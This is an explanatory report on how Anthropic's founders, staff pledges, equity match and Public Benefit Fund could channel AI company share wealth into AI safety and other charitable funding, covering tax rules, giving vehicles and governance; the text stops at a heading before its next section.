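# Wealth from Frontier AI Company Shares as a Source of AI Safety Funding

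## How do shares in an AI company become money for safety work?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some shareholders in these companies have said they will give a large part of their shares to charity: Anthropic's seven co-founders and many of its staff, a fund that Anthropic set up, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a few early investors. Many of them care about AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and some of the money will probably go there. Most of this wealth is still in stock, though, and has to pass through several people or organizations before it can pay a researcher's salary.

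Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026). Investors in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, paid $83 a share. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion with stock options and restricted stock included, and about $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Nearly all of the $81.3 billion raised went to the company, because existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares sold in the offering (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The co-founders' planned sales of about $260 million each would make up almost all of those 23.6 million, so the offering put a price on ordinary staff's shares but turned hardly any of them into cash.

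### What safety work costs, and who has paid for it

AI safety work includes technical research, tests of what models can do, policy work, and field-building (training and recruiting people). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists recent grants of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend); more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control untrustworthy models; and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

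Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It grew out of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away his fortune. So AI safety already depends heavily on one technology company's shares. Other donors also supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for much of the rest of the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

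The newest count of the whole field is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grant platform updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
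| Seven smaller funders together | $32m | $138m |
| Sum of the rows | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

These sums are rough, partly because one funder on the list gives to another, so some money is counted twice. Manifund also leaves out government programmes and what the labs spend on their own safety teams, and its $409 million for Coefficient Giving comes from a broader count than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2025. About half a billion dollars is a fair estimate for that year. The 2026 figures need more caution because they are plans, and grantees will spend part of the $1 billion committed by Coefficient Giving in later years. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is itself lab-linked money, the 2026 baseline is about $1.6 billion. That is still a steep rise, given that Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million in 2024.

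Almost none of the growth in safety funding came from new kinds of donor. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) pointed out that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had brought in few dollars from people newly convinced of the cause. Lab staff who give from their own shares would be a new kind of donor.

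### How an employee comes to own a share she can give

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024 and her pay included equity. The company's board must first approve the grant. Equity can come as options, which let her buy shares later at a price fixed on the grant date, or as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to hand over shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's board approved about 91 million RSUs at a value of roughly $64 each, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

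The equity then vests, meaning the employee gradually comes to own it by staying in the job, over four years at a typical technology company. If she leaves early, she loses whatever has not vested.

At any point she may pledge some of it. A pledge is a stated intention to give, and often nobody could enforce it, so she could change her mind and spend the money on something else. Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, said that the Giving What We Can pledge is unenforceable. Three prominent Anthropic figures have signed that pledge, which is a promise to give at least 10% of one's income. Anthropic's equity match gives her a reason to follow through, because the company may add shares of its own to those an employee gives to charity. For people whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, the rate is one share for each share given.

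She needs a buyer to turn the rest into cash, and before the listing the company largely decided who could buy. Anthropic did not let special-purpose vehicles (companies that exist to hold one investment and resell slices of it) buy its stock, Axios reported in *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), though Axios doubted that the company would do much to enforce the rule. The approved route was a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company may sell some of their shares. In a 2025 buyback, staff who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company allowed up to $6 billion of sales in another round in early 2026.

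Employees who sold in these rounds received far less than the IPO price. By Protos' figures, adjusted for a later share split, the 2025 buyback's valuation implies a price of about $5.61 a share, and the 2026 tender paid $25.91, against $83 at the listing. An employee who sold in 2025 to donate the cash gave about a fifteenth of what the same shares would have fetched in the IPO, but the charity received the money about eighteen months sooner.

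Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, its shares have many buyers, but a lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period. In a November 2026 story carried by KSL, the Associated Press reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Why donors give the share and not the cash

Once the engineer is allowed to sell or transfer her shares, she can either sell them and donate the proceeds or donate the shares and let the charity sell them. US tax law strongly favours donating the shares.

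Suppose an employee used options to buy 10,000 shares at $3 each and has held them for more than a year. At $83 a share they are worth $830,000, of which $800,000 is gain. If she sells them, she pays $190,400 in federal tax on the gain at the top rate of 23.8% and has $639,600 left to give. If she gives the shares instead, neither she nor an ordinary public charity pays tax on the gain, and the charity receives the full $830,000 when it sells them.

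She can also deduct the value of the gift from her taxable income, which saves people in the top bracket about 35 cents of federal tax per dollar deducted. Giving the shares saves her about $290,500, while giving the cash left after selling them and paying tax saves her about $223,900. So if she gives the shares, the charity gets $190,400 more and she keeps about $66,600 more. California, where much of Anthropic's staff lives, taxes gains at up to 13.3%, which could increase the difference for the charity by another $106,400.

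The example overstates the tax savings for some people. Tax law counts the value of RSU shares as wages when the employee receives them, and only growth after that counts as capital gain. Someone who receives RSU shares at $83 and donates them at $83 therefore avoids no capital gains tax. If a donor has already committed to sell her shares in a tender offer when she gives them away, the tax authorities can also treat the sale as hers and tax her on it.

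For the very rich, the deduction matters much less than the tax they avoid on the gain, because only the deduction is capped. A donor can deduct gifts of shares to a public charity only up to 30% of her income in a year, and can carry any excess forward for five years. If a co-founder's only income in 2026 were the roughly $260 million from the IPO sale, she could deduct at most about $78 million that year, even if she gave billions.

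### Foundations, donor-advised funds and LLCs

Most donors first put their shares into a legal vehicle that holds the money and makes grants from it, rather than giving the shares directly to a research group. The choice of vehicle determines who controls the money and whether anyone has to spend it.

| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund (DAF) | Limited liability company (LLC) |
|---|---|---|---|
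| Who decides on grants | A board, which the donor usually picks | The charity that hosts the account, on the donor's advice | The owner |
| Minimum yearly payout | About 5% of investment assets | None | None |
| Cap on holding one business | Generally 20% of the voting stock, counting what the donor and family own | The same | None |
| Income tax deduction for listed shares | Market value, up to 20% of income | Market value, up to 30% of income | None until the LLC gives to a charity |
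| Tax when the vehicle sells | 1.39% of the gain | None | The owner's normal rate |

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It must pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, which is about $50 million for a foundation that holds $1 billion. If its shares rise by 10% a year, its assets will still grow. A foundation can also meet the requirement by granting to a donor-advised fund (DAF), which has no deadline for paying the money out.

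The cap on business holdings exists to stop families from using charities to control companies. A foundation that receives too large a block of shares as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. A 2023 Mondaq article by lawyers at Withers describes a public company's founder who left a large amount of stock to his family foundation. The family then had to find a way to sell without flooding the market. A single Anthropic co-founder is unlikely to face this problem, because the cap does not apply to a foundation that holds 2% or less of a company. Business Today valued each founder's remaining stake at a little over $18 billion, or about 1.3% of the company, at a price that would have valued the whole company at $1.41 trillion.

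A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. The gift is final. The donor takes the whole deduction at once, the charity owns the assets, and the donor can then only recommend grants, though the charity nearly always agrees. Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. Before the listing, a DAF also had a large tax advantage. A donor who gives private-company shares to a foundation can generally deduct only what she paid for them, so the engineer's deduction would have been $30,000 at a foundation but based on the full appraised value at a DAF. The drawback is that the law sets no deadline for the money to leave the account. UA.News, in *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relayed TechCrunch's warning that gifts through such funds may therefore have less effect at first.

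A donor can give through an LLC, which is an ordinary company that the donor owns. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, to which they pledged 99% of their Facebook wealth. Withers lawyers wrote on Mondaq that the couple got no upfront tax benefit and in return avoided many of the restrictions on charities. An LLC can invest in start-ups, lobby and back candidates. It can also give nothing, since the money still belongs to its owner. A company can also own such a vehicle. Anthropic, for example, owns the Public Benefit Fund and has committed 5% of its shares to it.

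The restrictions matter for AI safety because much of the work is political or happens outside established charities. A foundation faces heavy tax penalties if it pays for lobbying. A DAF cannot make grants to individuals, so it cannot pay an independent researcher directly. No charity can fund a candidate, so Anthropic employees had to use their own taxed income for the $401,250 that Transformer counted in their gifts to four politicians' campaigns. Public charities can face similar difficulties. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years a main source of small AI safety grants. Its managers closed it in August 2026, partly because of institutional difficulty with grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy work, according to Manifund.

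### From the vehicle to the grantee

Some Anthropic shares have already gone through most of this process. Employees gave vested shares to charity in August 2026, and Anthropic booked a $2 billion expense for matching the gifts. In October it delivered about 28 million shares to cover the match, from which Protos calculated that the board valued the stock at about $71.43 a share. These were Class N shares, which carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that Class N shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity that sells them on the market need not accept a lower price for the missing votes.

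After the transfer, the charity that holds the shares decides when to sell them, subject to any remaining lock-up. Many hosts of donor-advised funds sell listed stock soon after they receive it. A foundation's board can keep the shares for years, hoping for a higher price or out of loyalty to the founder. While it does, the amount it can spend on safety work rises and falls with the lab's share price.

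Once the money is in a giving vehicle, someone still has to choose a grantee. Donors can choose alone, follow an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, or give through one of Coefficient Giving's funds. This step can be quick. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute twelve days after the first conversation. A grant can also fall through late. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had already published because of the recipient's public statements, according to Manifund. Some groups turn the money down. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives.

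## What have Anthropic's founders and staff promised to give?

Seven people founded Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each has promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, about $112 billion in total at the IPO price. About half of the company's staff have also pledged shares, worth perhaps $20 billion at the same price, and Anthropic has promised to add more than twice as many shares of its own. The founders' promise is by far the largest, but staff have a much stronger incentive to keep theirs, and some have already given shares away.

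### The founders' 80%

Press accounts trace the founders' pledge to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 26 January 2026. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, and that most of AI's economic effects had yet to arrive. He argued that wealthy people had an obligation to help with the problem, and regretted that many in the technology industry had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He offered the pledge as a response to inequality and gave no figure for AI safety.

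Fore reported the January pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the pledge in the S-1, the registration document Anthropic made public on 26 October, covers "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic". The two versions are nearly equivalent today because almost all of the founders' wealth is Anthropic stock. They could diverge as founders sell shares, since cash from a sale counts as wealth but not as equity in Anthropic.

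The founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $14 billion before the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Tom Brown holds the most, about 244 million, and Sam McCandlish the fewest, about 231 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. The seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion.

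| Date | Valuation or share price | 80% of the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Forbes estimates of the founders' wealth, made when the last valuation was $183bn | about $21bn |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $37.8bn |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $79.4bn |
| 18 November 2026 (IPO price) | $83 a share | $112bn |
| 23 November 2026 (market close) | $87.64 a share | about $118bn |

The pledge became more than five times as valuable in ten months, though no founder promised more shares. The February figure is probably a little high. Transformer calculated it from a Forbes estimate that each founder held 1.8% of the company. The share counts that Anthropic later disclosed give a value of about $35 billion at the $25.91 per share that investors paid in February.

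The founders have sold very little. Each planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the IPO, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. That is about 1.4% of a typical founder's stake. The sale would have brought each founder about $250 million at $74 a share, the middle of the price range Anthropic first marketed, and would bring about $275 million at $83. Protos reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had also sold some shares in the April tender offer, as had Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy.

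The seven founders would sell about $1.9 billion of shares in the IPO. The S-1 doesn't make clear whether their pledge to give 80% to charity covers that money. If it does, the charitable share would be about $1.5 billion, close to the combined amount that AI safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give in 2026.

### Can the founders change their minds?

In its S-1, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not legally bind them (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, or how much, so even the 80% figure is only an intention.

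American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, particularly when the charity has spent money because of it. The founders' pledge looks unenforceable on that basis, because they have named no recipient, so no charity could easily claim that it relied on the money, and everyone has notice from the S-1 that the pledge can change. If a founder died, the promise would not bind the heirs.

According to Sataua, the S-1 also leaves the founders free to use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles. A founder could take shares back from her own LLC, so an announcement that she has "dedicated" them would mean little until she also named the vehicle.

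Founders who want to run their company may delay giving away shares because they usually give up votes too. That reason does not apply at Anthropic, where the seven founders vote together through a limited liability company that holds a single special share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and Anthropic gave it no economic value. A founder stays in the group as long as she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares she held at the IPO, so she could give away 98% of her stake, more than the 80% in the pledge, and still help decide how the group votes. The founders' control is limited however much they give, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

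The founders also cannot give most of the money soon. Their lock-up lasts up to a year from 18 November 2026, Canelakes reported. It can end earlier, once Anthropic has published its results for the third quarter of 2027, and part of their stock may be released after about 180 days. After that, giving is up to them, and the record of earlier technology donors is the best guide to whether they will.

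### How the equity match works

Anthropic has made a more concrete promise to match shares that its staff give to charity. It adds three shares for each one given by people who joined early, and one for each given by people with offer letters from 17 May 2024 or later. It will reportedly match up to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later hire's.

Suppose an early employee owns a million shares and gives half of them. The company adds 1.5 million, so charities receive two million shares. At $83 a share, those are worth $166 million, and she keeps shares worth $41.5 million. If a later hire with 100,000 shares gives a quarter of them, the company adds 25,000. Charities receive 50,000 shares worth about $4.2 million, and he keeps shares worth about $6.2 million.

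Few donors get terms as good as the early employee's. Each $83 share she gives saves her about $29 in federal income tax, if she has enough income to use the deduction, so it costs her at most $54. Charities end up with four shares worth $332 in total, or about $6 for every dollar she gives up. The later hire's gift produces about $3 per dollar.

According to plan terms quoted by Protos, Anthropic matches each "donated share equivalent", so a pledge alone does not trigger a match. If an early employee drops her pledge, the charities she would have chosen lose four shares for every one she keeps. This gives her a strong reason to follow through, but only if she still cares about those charities.

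At least most of the founders' pledge seems to fall outside the match. Anthropic has reserved just over 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News. Matching 1.35 billion founder shares would take far more, even at one for one.

The company's other shareholders pay for the match, because every share that Anthropic gives away reduces their part of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described it as a non-cash expense that prospective investors found in the company's accounts. The reserved shares equal about 3.3% of the company, counting stock options and unvested stock. Outside investors benefit because the match gives staff a reason to stay until their shares vest, though Anthropic could presumably have retained them for less. The match rate is lower for people hired since May 2024, so their pledges cost shareholders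 less but also bring charities less.

### How much have staff pledged?

The prospectus gives the number of shares reserved for the match, 550 million, but the number that staff have pledged is an estimate based on that figure. Staff would have pledged about 183 million shares if every pledge came from an early employee and was matched three for one, and 550 million if every pledge came from a newer employee and was matched one for one. At $95 a share, the price TechCrunch used, the pledges would be worth between $17 billion and $52 billion.

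TechCrunch's own estimate, as Canelakes reported it, was about $23 billion at that price, or roughly 242 million shares. Only one split between early and newer staff fits both numbers. If early staff pledged E shares and newer staff pledged N, then:

- E + N = 242 million (the shares pledged)
- 3E + N = 550 million (the shares that the company must add)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2E = 308 million, so early staff would have pledged 154 million shares and newer staff 88 million. Matching the early staff's pledges would take 462 million shares, or 84% of the reserve.

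The estimate changes fairly little if the 84% is somewhat wrong. If early staff accounted for 70% of the reserve, total pledges would be about 293 million shares, or $28 billion at $95. At 95% of the reserve, they would be about 202 million shares, or $19 billion. The match is worth about $52 billion at $95 in every case, because the number of reserved shares stays the same. At 84% and the IPO price of $83, staff pledges come to about $20 billion and the match to about $46 billion.

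These sums cover only pledges made before 30 September, so later pledges would add to both. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Half of a workforce of 5,300 would be about 2,650 people, and their average pledge would be about 91,000 shares, or $7.6 million at the IPO price. Former employees may also have pledged, which would lower the average. The typical pledge is probably much smaller than the average, because early employees hold far more stock.

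When Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October, it said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The fund's 5%, the founders' pledge of about 8%, the 3.3% match and the estimated 1.4% from staff pledges add up to just under 18%. Rounding could explain most of the difference, or staff may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated. Either way, the founders' revocable pledge makes up almost half of the shares that Anthropic describes as dedicated to the public good.

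### What staff have already given

It is unclear whether Anthropic or a charity could force an employee to honour a pledge. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the final total would depend on whether employees fulfil their commitments, which suggests that they can still back out. Anthropic's accounts fit that reading, because the company booked its $2 billion expense in the quarter when staff donated shares, as it would if its promise to match depended on their gifts. But this evidence is indirect, since the match could be due only on completed gifts even if the pledges are binding. It is safer to count a pledge as money only once the employee has transferred the shares.

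| | Founders' pledge | Staff pledges | Company match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | about 1.35 billion | about 242 million (estimate) | over 550 million |
| Value at $83 | $112bn | about $20bn | about $46bn |
| Can the giver withdraw? | Yes | Unclear | The company owes it only when staff give |

Charities have already received between 37 million and 56 million shares from the August 2026 gifts and Anthropic's match, worth $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic's match was about 28 million shares. Staff must have given between 9 million, if all the donors were early employees, and 28 million, if all were newer ones. If the August donors had the same mix of early and newer staff as the pledges overall, the total would be about 40 million shares, or $3.3 billion.

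That is about twice what AI safety funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give in 2026, although donors may give to any cause. It is also only about 5% of the shares that staff and the company have together promised. Counting gifts from before August would raise that percentage.

The amount of August stock that went into donor-advised funds is not public. Gifts to these funds are final but have no payout deadline, so the amount matters more for when charities can spend the money than for whether it stays committed to charity. A lock-up of up to 180 days covers most of the remaining staff shares, but it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results.

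### Which causes do they favour?

The founders have said little publicly about where their money will go, and most of the causes they have mentioned are not AI safety. Dario Amodei linked the pledge to inequality. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's prosperity around the world, Boston 25 News reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

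Some founders showed earlier signs of interest in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good and that supplied many early AI safety donors. Jared Kaplan has recalled that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. In 2010 Amodei became the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, the group behind the 10% pledge. Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also joined, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). But the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from EA, as Transformer noted, and a promise Dario Amodei made as a student is limited evidence of how he would give away $16 billion now.

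Staff have closer ties to effective altruism (EA). Takvim counted at least 50 current and former employees among Giving What We Can's members, including Amanda Askell, who works on the ethical framework for Anthropic's models, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Ben Mann explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer calls him a co-founder, but he is not one of the seven who made the 80% pledge.

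Fifty people are only about 2% of those who seem to take part in the match, so the membership list is a poor guide to what most participants want. It may be a better guide to what the largest donors want. If the company's matching shares go to the causes each employee picks, people hired before 17 May 2024 would direct about 616 million of the roughly 792 million shares in the scheme, or 78%. That includes 154 million of their own shares and 462 million that the company would add. Anthropic was much smaller when it hired them, and Takvim described its first employees as influenced by effective altruism.

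People close to the likely donors expect much of the money to reach safety groups. UA.News reported that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions pointed to organisations associated with EA and to AI safety research. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. These are informed guesses, and neither source gave a percentage. Donors with EA views also disagree about which causes matter most.

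Animal welfare and global health are two of the main causes competing with AI safety for the money. Takvim listed animal welfare among the causes that staff discuss most, and reported that some employees had invited charity representatives to Anthropic's San Francisco offices in recent months to help them plan their giving. Employees who give through GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their impact, would mostly fund malaria prevention and similar programmes in poor countries. Some staff also give to political campaigns, but those gifts are not matched.

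Charities have little direct access to the donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving were perhaps more important.

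## What is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and who controls it?

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is an Anthropic-owned company that holds about 847 million Anthropic shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic announced it on 18 October 2026, a month before the listing. The founders and staff have promised their own shares, but all of Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost of this fund. Anthropic's board controls the money for now. One percent of it would be about $700 million, more than the whole AI safety field received in 2025, but Anthropic has given little sign that it plans to make AI safety grants.

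### Has Anthropic already handed over the shares?

In the October announcement, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, it wrote in its S-1 that it had already "contributed" 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) found no mention of a stockholder vote in the S-1 and could not confirm that one took place. Stockholders probably approved the commitment in the days between, since Anthropic was still private and stockholders of a private Delaware company can usually approve a measure by written consent, without a meeting.

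The 5% is based on Anthropic's share count on 30 June, including stock options and unvested stock. Anthropic has issued many shares since then, most of them in the IPO, so the fund's stake is now closer to 4.7%. Press reports often value the stake at $80 billion because TechCrunch used a price of $95 a share. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, it was worth about $74 billion.

Anthropic contributed the shares to a subsidiary it wholly owns, so no outsider has received anything. According to Token Runner's account of the S-1, the shares are legally outstanding, but Anthropic excludes them from the share count in its financial statements while the subsidiary holds them. The other shareholders' claim on Anthropic's profits will shrink only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

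### How could the fund grow?

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The announcement did not give the starting point, but the S-1 sets it at the IPO price. The first milestone is therefore $124.50, as UA.News also reported.

The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November, so the board cannot add shares before April 2027.

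The table shows the most the fund could hold if the board used every step in full, the fund kept all its shares, and Anthropic issued no other stock. It starts from the roughly 18 billion shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO.

| Share price | Shares in the fund | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (IPO) | 0.85 billion | $70bn |
| $124.50 | 1.21 billion | $150bn |
| $186.75 | 1.58 billion | $294bn |
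| $280.13 | 1.95 billion | $547bn |

Anthropic compared these steps to the "escalating compensation awards" that technology companies commonly offer their executives, and said it was directing that equity to the public instead. But an executive who meets the targets in her contract can usually demand her shares, while Anthropic's board may decline to add any. If the share price rose 50% and the board issued the full 2%, each existing share would still be worth about 47% more than before.

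### Why did Anthropic choose an LLC?

Anthropic said it wanted "adjustability between different forms of giving". An LLC can pay people directly and does not have to make the yearly payout required of foundations.

The most important advantage of an LLC may be its ability to pay individuals directly. A charity can give cash to people in need, as GiveDirectly does for poor households, but it would have trouble paying, say, every accountant who lost a job to AI, whether or not they needed help. An LLC could make those payments. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, drew the distinction too broadly when he told the Associated Press that an LLC could make payouts to individuals that a charity could not, as Boston 25 News reported.

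Using an LLC also means that Anthropic gets no tax deduction until it gives to a charity, but the loss is small. A company can generally deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income in a year, so Anthropic could use only a small part of the deduction on a $70 billion gift.

The LLC's flexibility also means that Anthropic could do nothing with the shares. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* that the fund would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. The S-1, as Token Runner quotes it, supports him by allowing the fund's shares to be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold".

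It is also unclear who would stop Anthropic from taking the shares back. State attorneys general can sue to protect money that belongs to a charity, but this money belongs to a business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they would gain if the company kept the stock. The main protection is that Anthropic has advertised the fund to customers, regulators and its own staff, and would be embarrassed to take the shares back.

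Outsiders may also learn little about the grants, because LLCs have fewer disclosure duties than foundations, which must publish a list of their grants every year. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Anthropic plans to publish a public-benefit report, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Its accounts as a listed company should also show large gifts of stock, though perhaps not who received them. For example, the S-1 discloses that the staff donation match cost $541 million in 2025 but gives no breakdown by charity.

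Some of these complaints could soon be out of date, because Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. Anthropic could address Dean's criticism by moving the shares to an independent body or binding itself to a payout schedule.

### The ban on political spending

Anthropic promised in the announcement that none of the equity in the fund would go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. It did not repeat this promise in the S-1.

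The ban does not cover the rest of the company. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, a political group, and described the gift as a way to draw attention to the debate over AI policy. The fund could also free up money for politics by paying for something Anthropic would otherwise have bought.

How strictly Anthropic reads its rule matters a lot for AI safety groups. American charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, and many policy groups do some. A strict reading would rule out grants to groups that lobby, while a loose one would only stop the fund from paying for the lobbying itself.

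### Who decides where the money goes?

Under the S-1, Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until it approves a governance structure. Three of the co-founders and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, reportedly oversee the fund, but until then they would have to act under the board's authority.

When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority. It listed seven directors, of whom only Dario and Daniela Amodei were founders. In principle, the Trust's appointees could therefore outvote Anthropic's executives on every grant.

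The founders have a good deal of power over the board, however. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sorted out the classes of stock:

- Class A is the ordinary share that the public buys. It carries votes and a claim on profits.
- Class N is the non-voting stock that Anthropic also uses for its staff match. The fund, Google and Amazon hold it.
- Class T lets the Trust elect its directors.
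- Class F is the founders' single share, which keeps its 50.1% of ordinary votes however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues.
- Class E gives staff votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The founders cannot direct the fund with their 50.1% of ordinary votes, because the board makes the grants. But thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. In such a vote, the staff who have pledged the most to charity would therefore have the most votes among employees. The Trust would gain power only after the Class F share expired, which requires enough founders to leave.

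The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* quoted a different worry from the software investor Vijar Kohli, who thought the fund would dilute other shareholders' votes and give influence to whoever ran it. He was writing before the S-1 came out. The fund's Class N shares cannot vote, so whoever controls the fund gains no power over Anthropic. When the fund sells shares, they become Class A and other public shareholders lose a little voting power, but the founders will keep their 50.1%.

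### Will any of it pay for AI safety?

In its announcement, Anthropic mostly suggested uses for the fund other than AI safety. It said that its work on AI safety, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and biomedical research would continue inside the company. Anthropic keeps this work in the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. For the fund, Anthropic suggested large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gave the effects of AI on workers as its main example.

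Direct payments could use up the fund quickly. Dividing all $70 billion equally among everyone in the United States would give each person only about $200. If Anthropic came to see the fund as its answer to mass unemployment, safety groups would compete with millions of workers for the money.

Anthropic's own reasoning is grounds for expecting some safety grants. It keeps safety research in-house because that helps the business, but this doesn't apply to much of the safety work done elsewhere. Anthropic has little commercial reason to pay for independent audits of its models, research on how governments could respond to an AI accident, or training for people who may go to work for its rivals. Nonprofits do all of these things, and nothing in the announcement excludes them. However, thezvi described the Trust that elects most of the board as a good governance body but not an AI safety body,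 so the board may not put safety first.

Estimates of future safety funding should exclude the fund until Anthropic makes a safety grant from it or names safety as one of its purposes. Even then, some groups might refuse the money. METR turns down donations from AI companies, and a grant from the fund would be a donation from Anthropic.

### Where does the $200 million for studying jobs come from?

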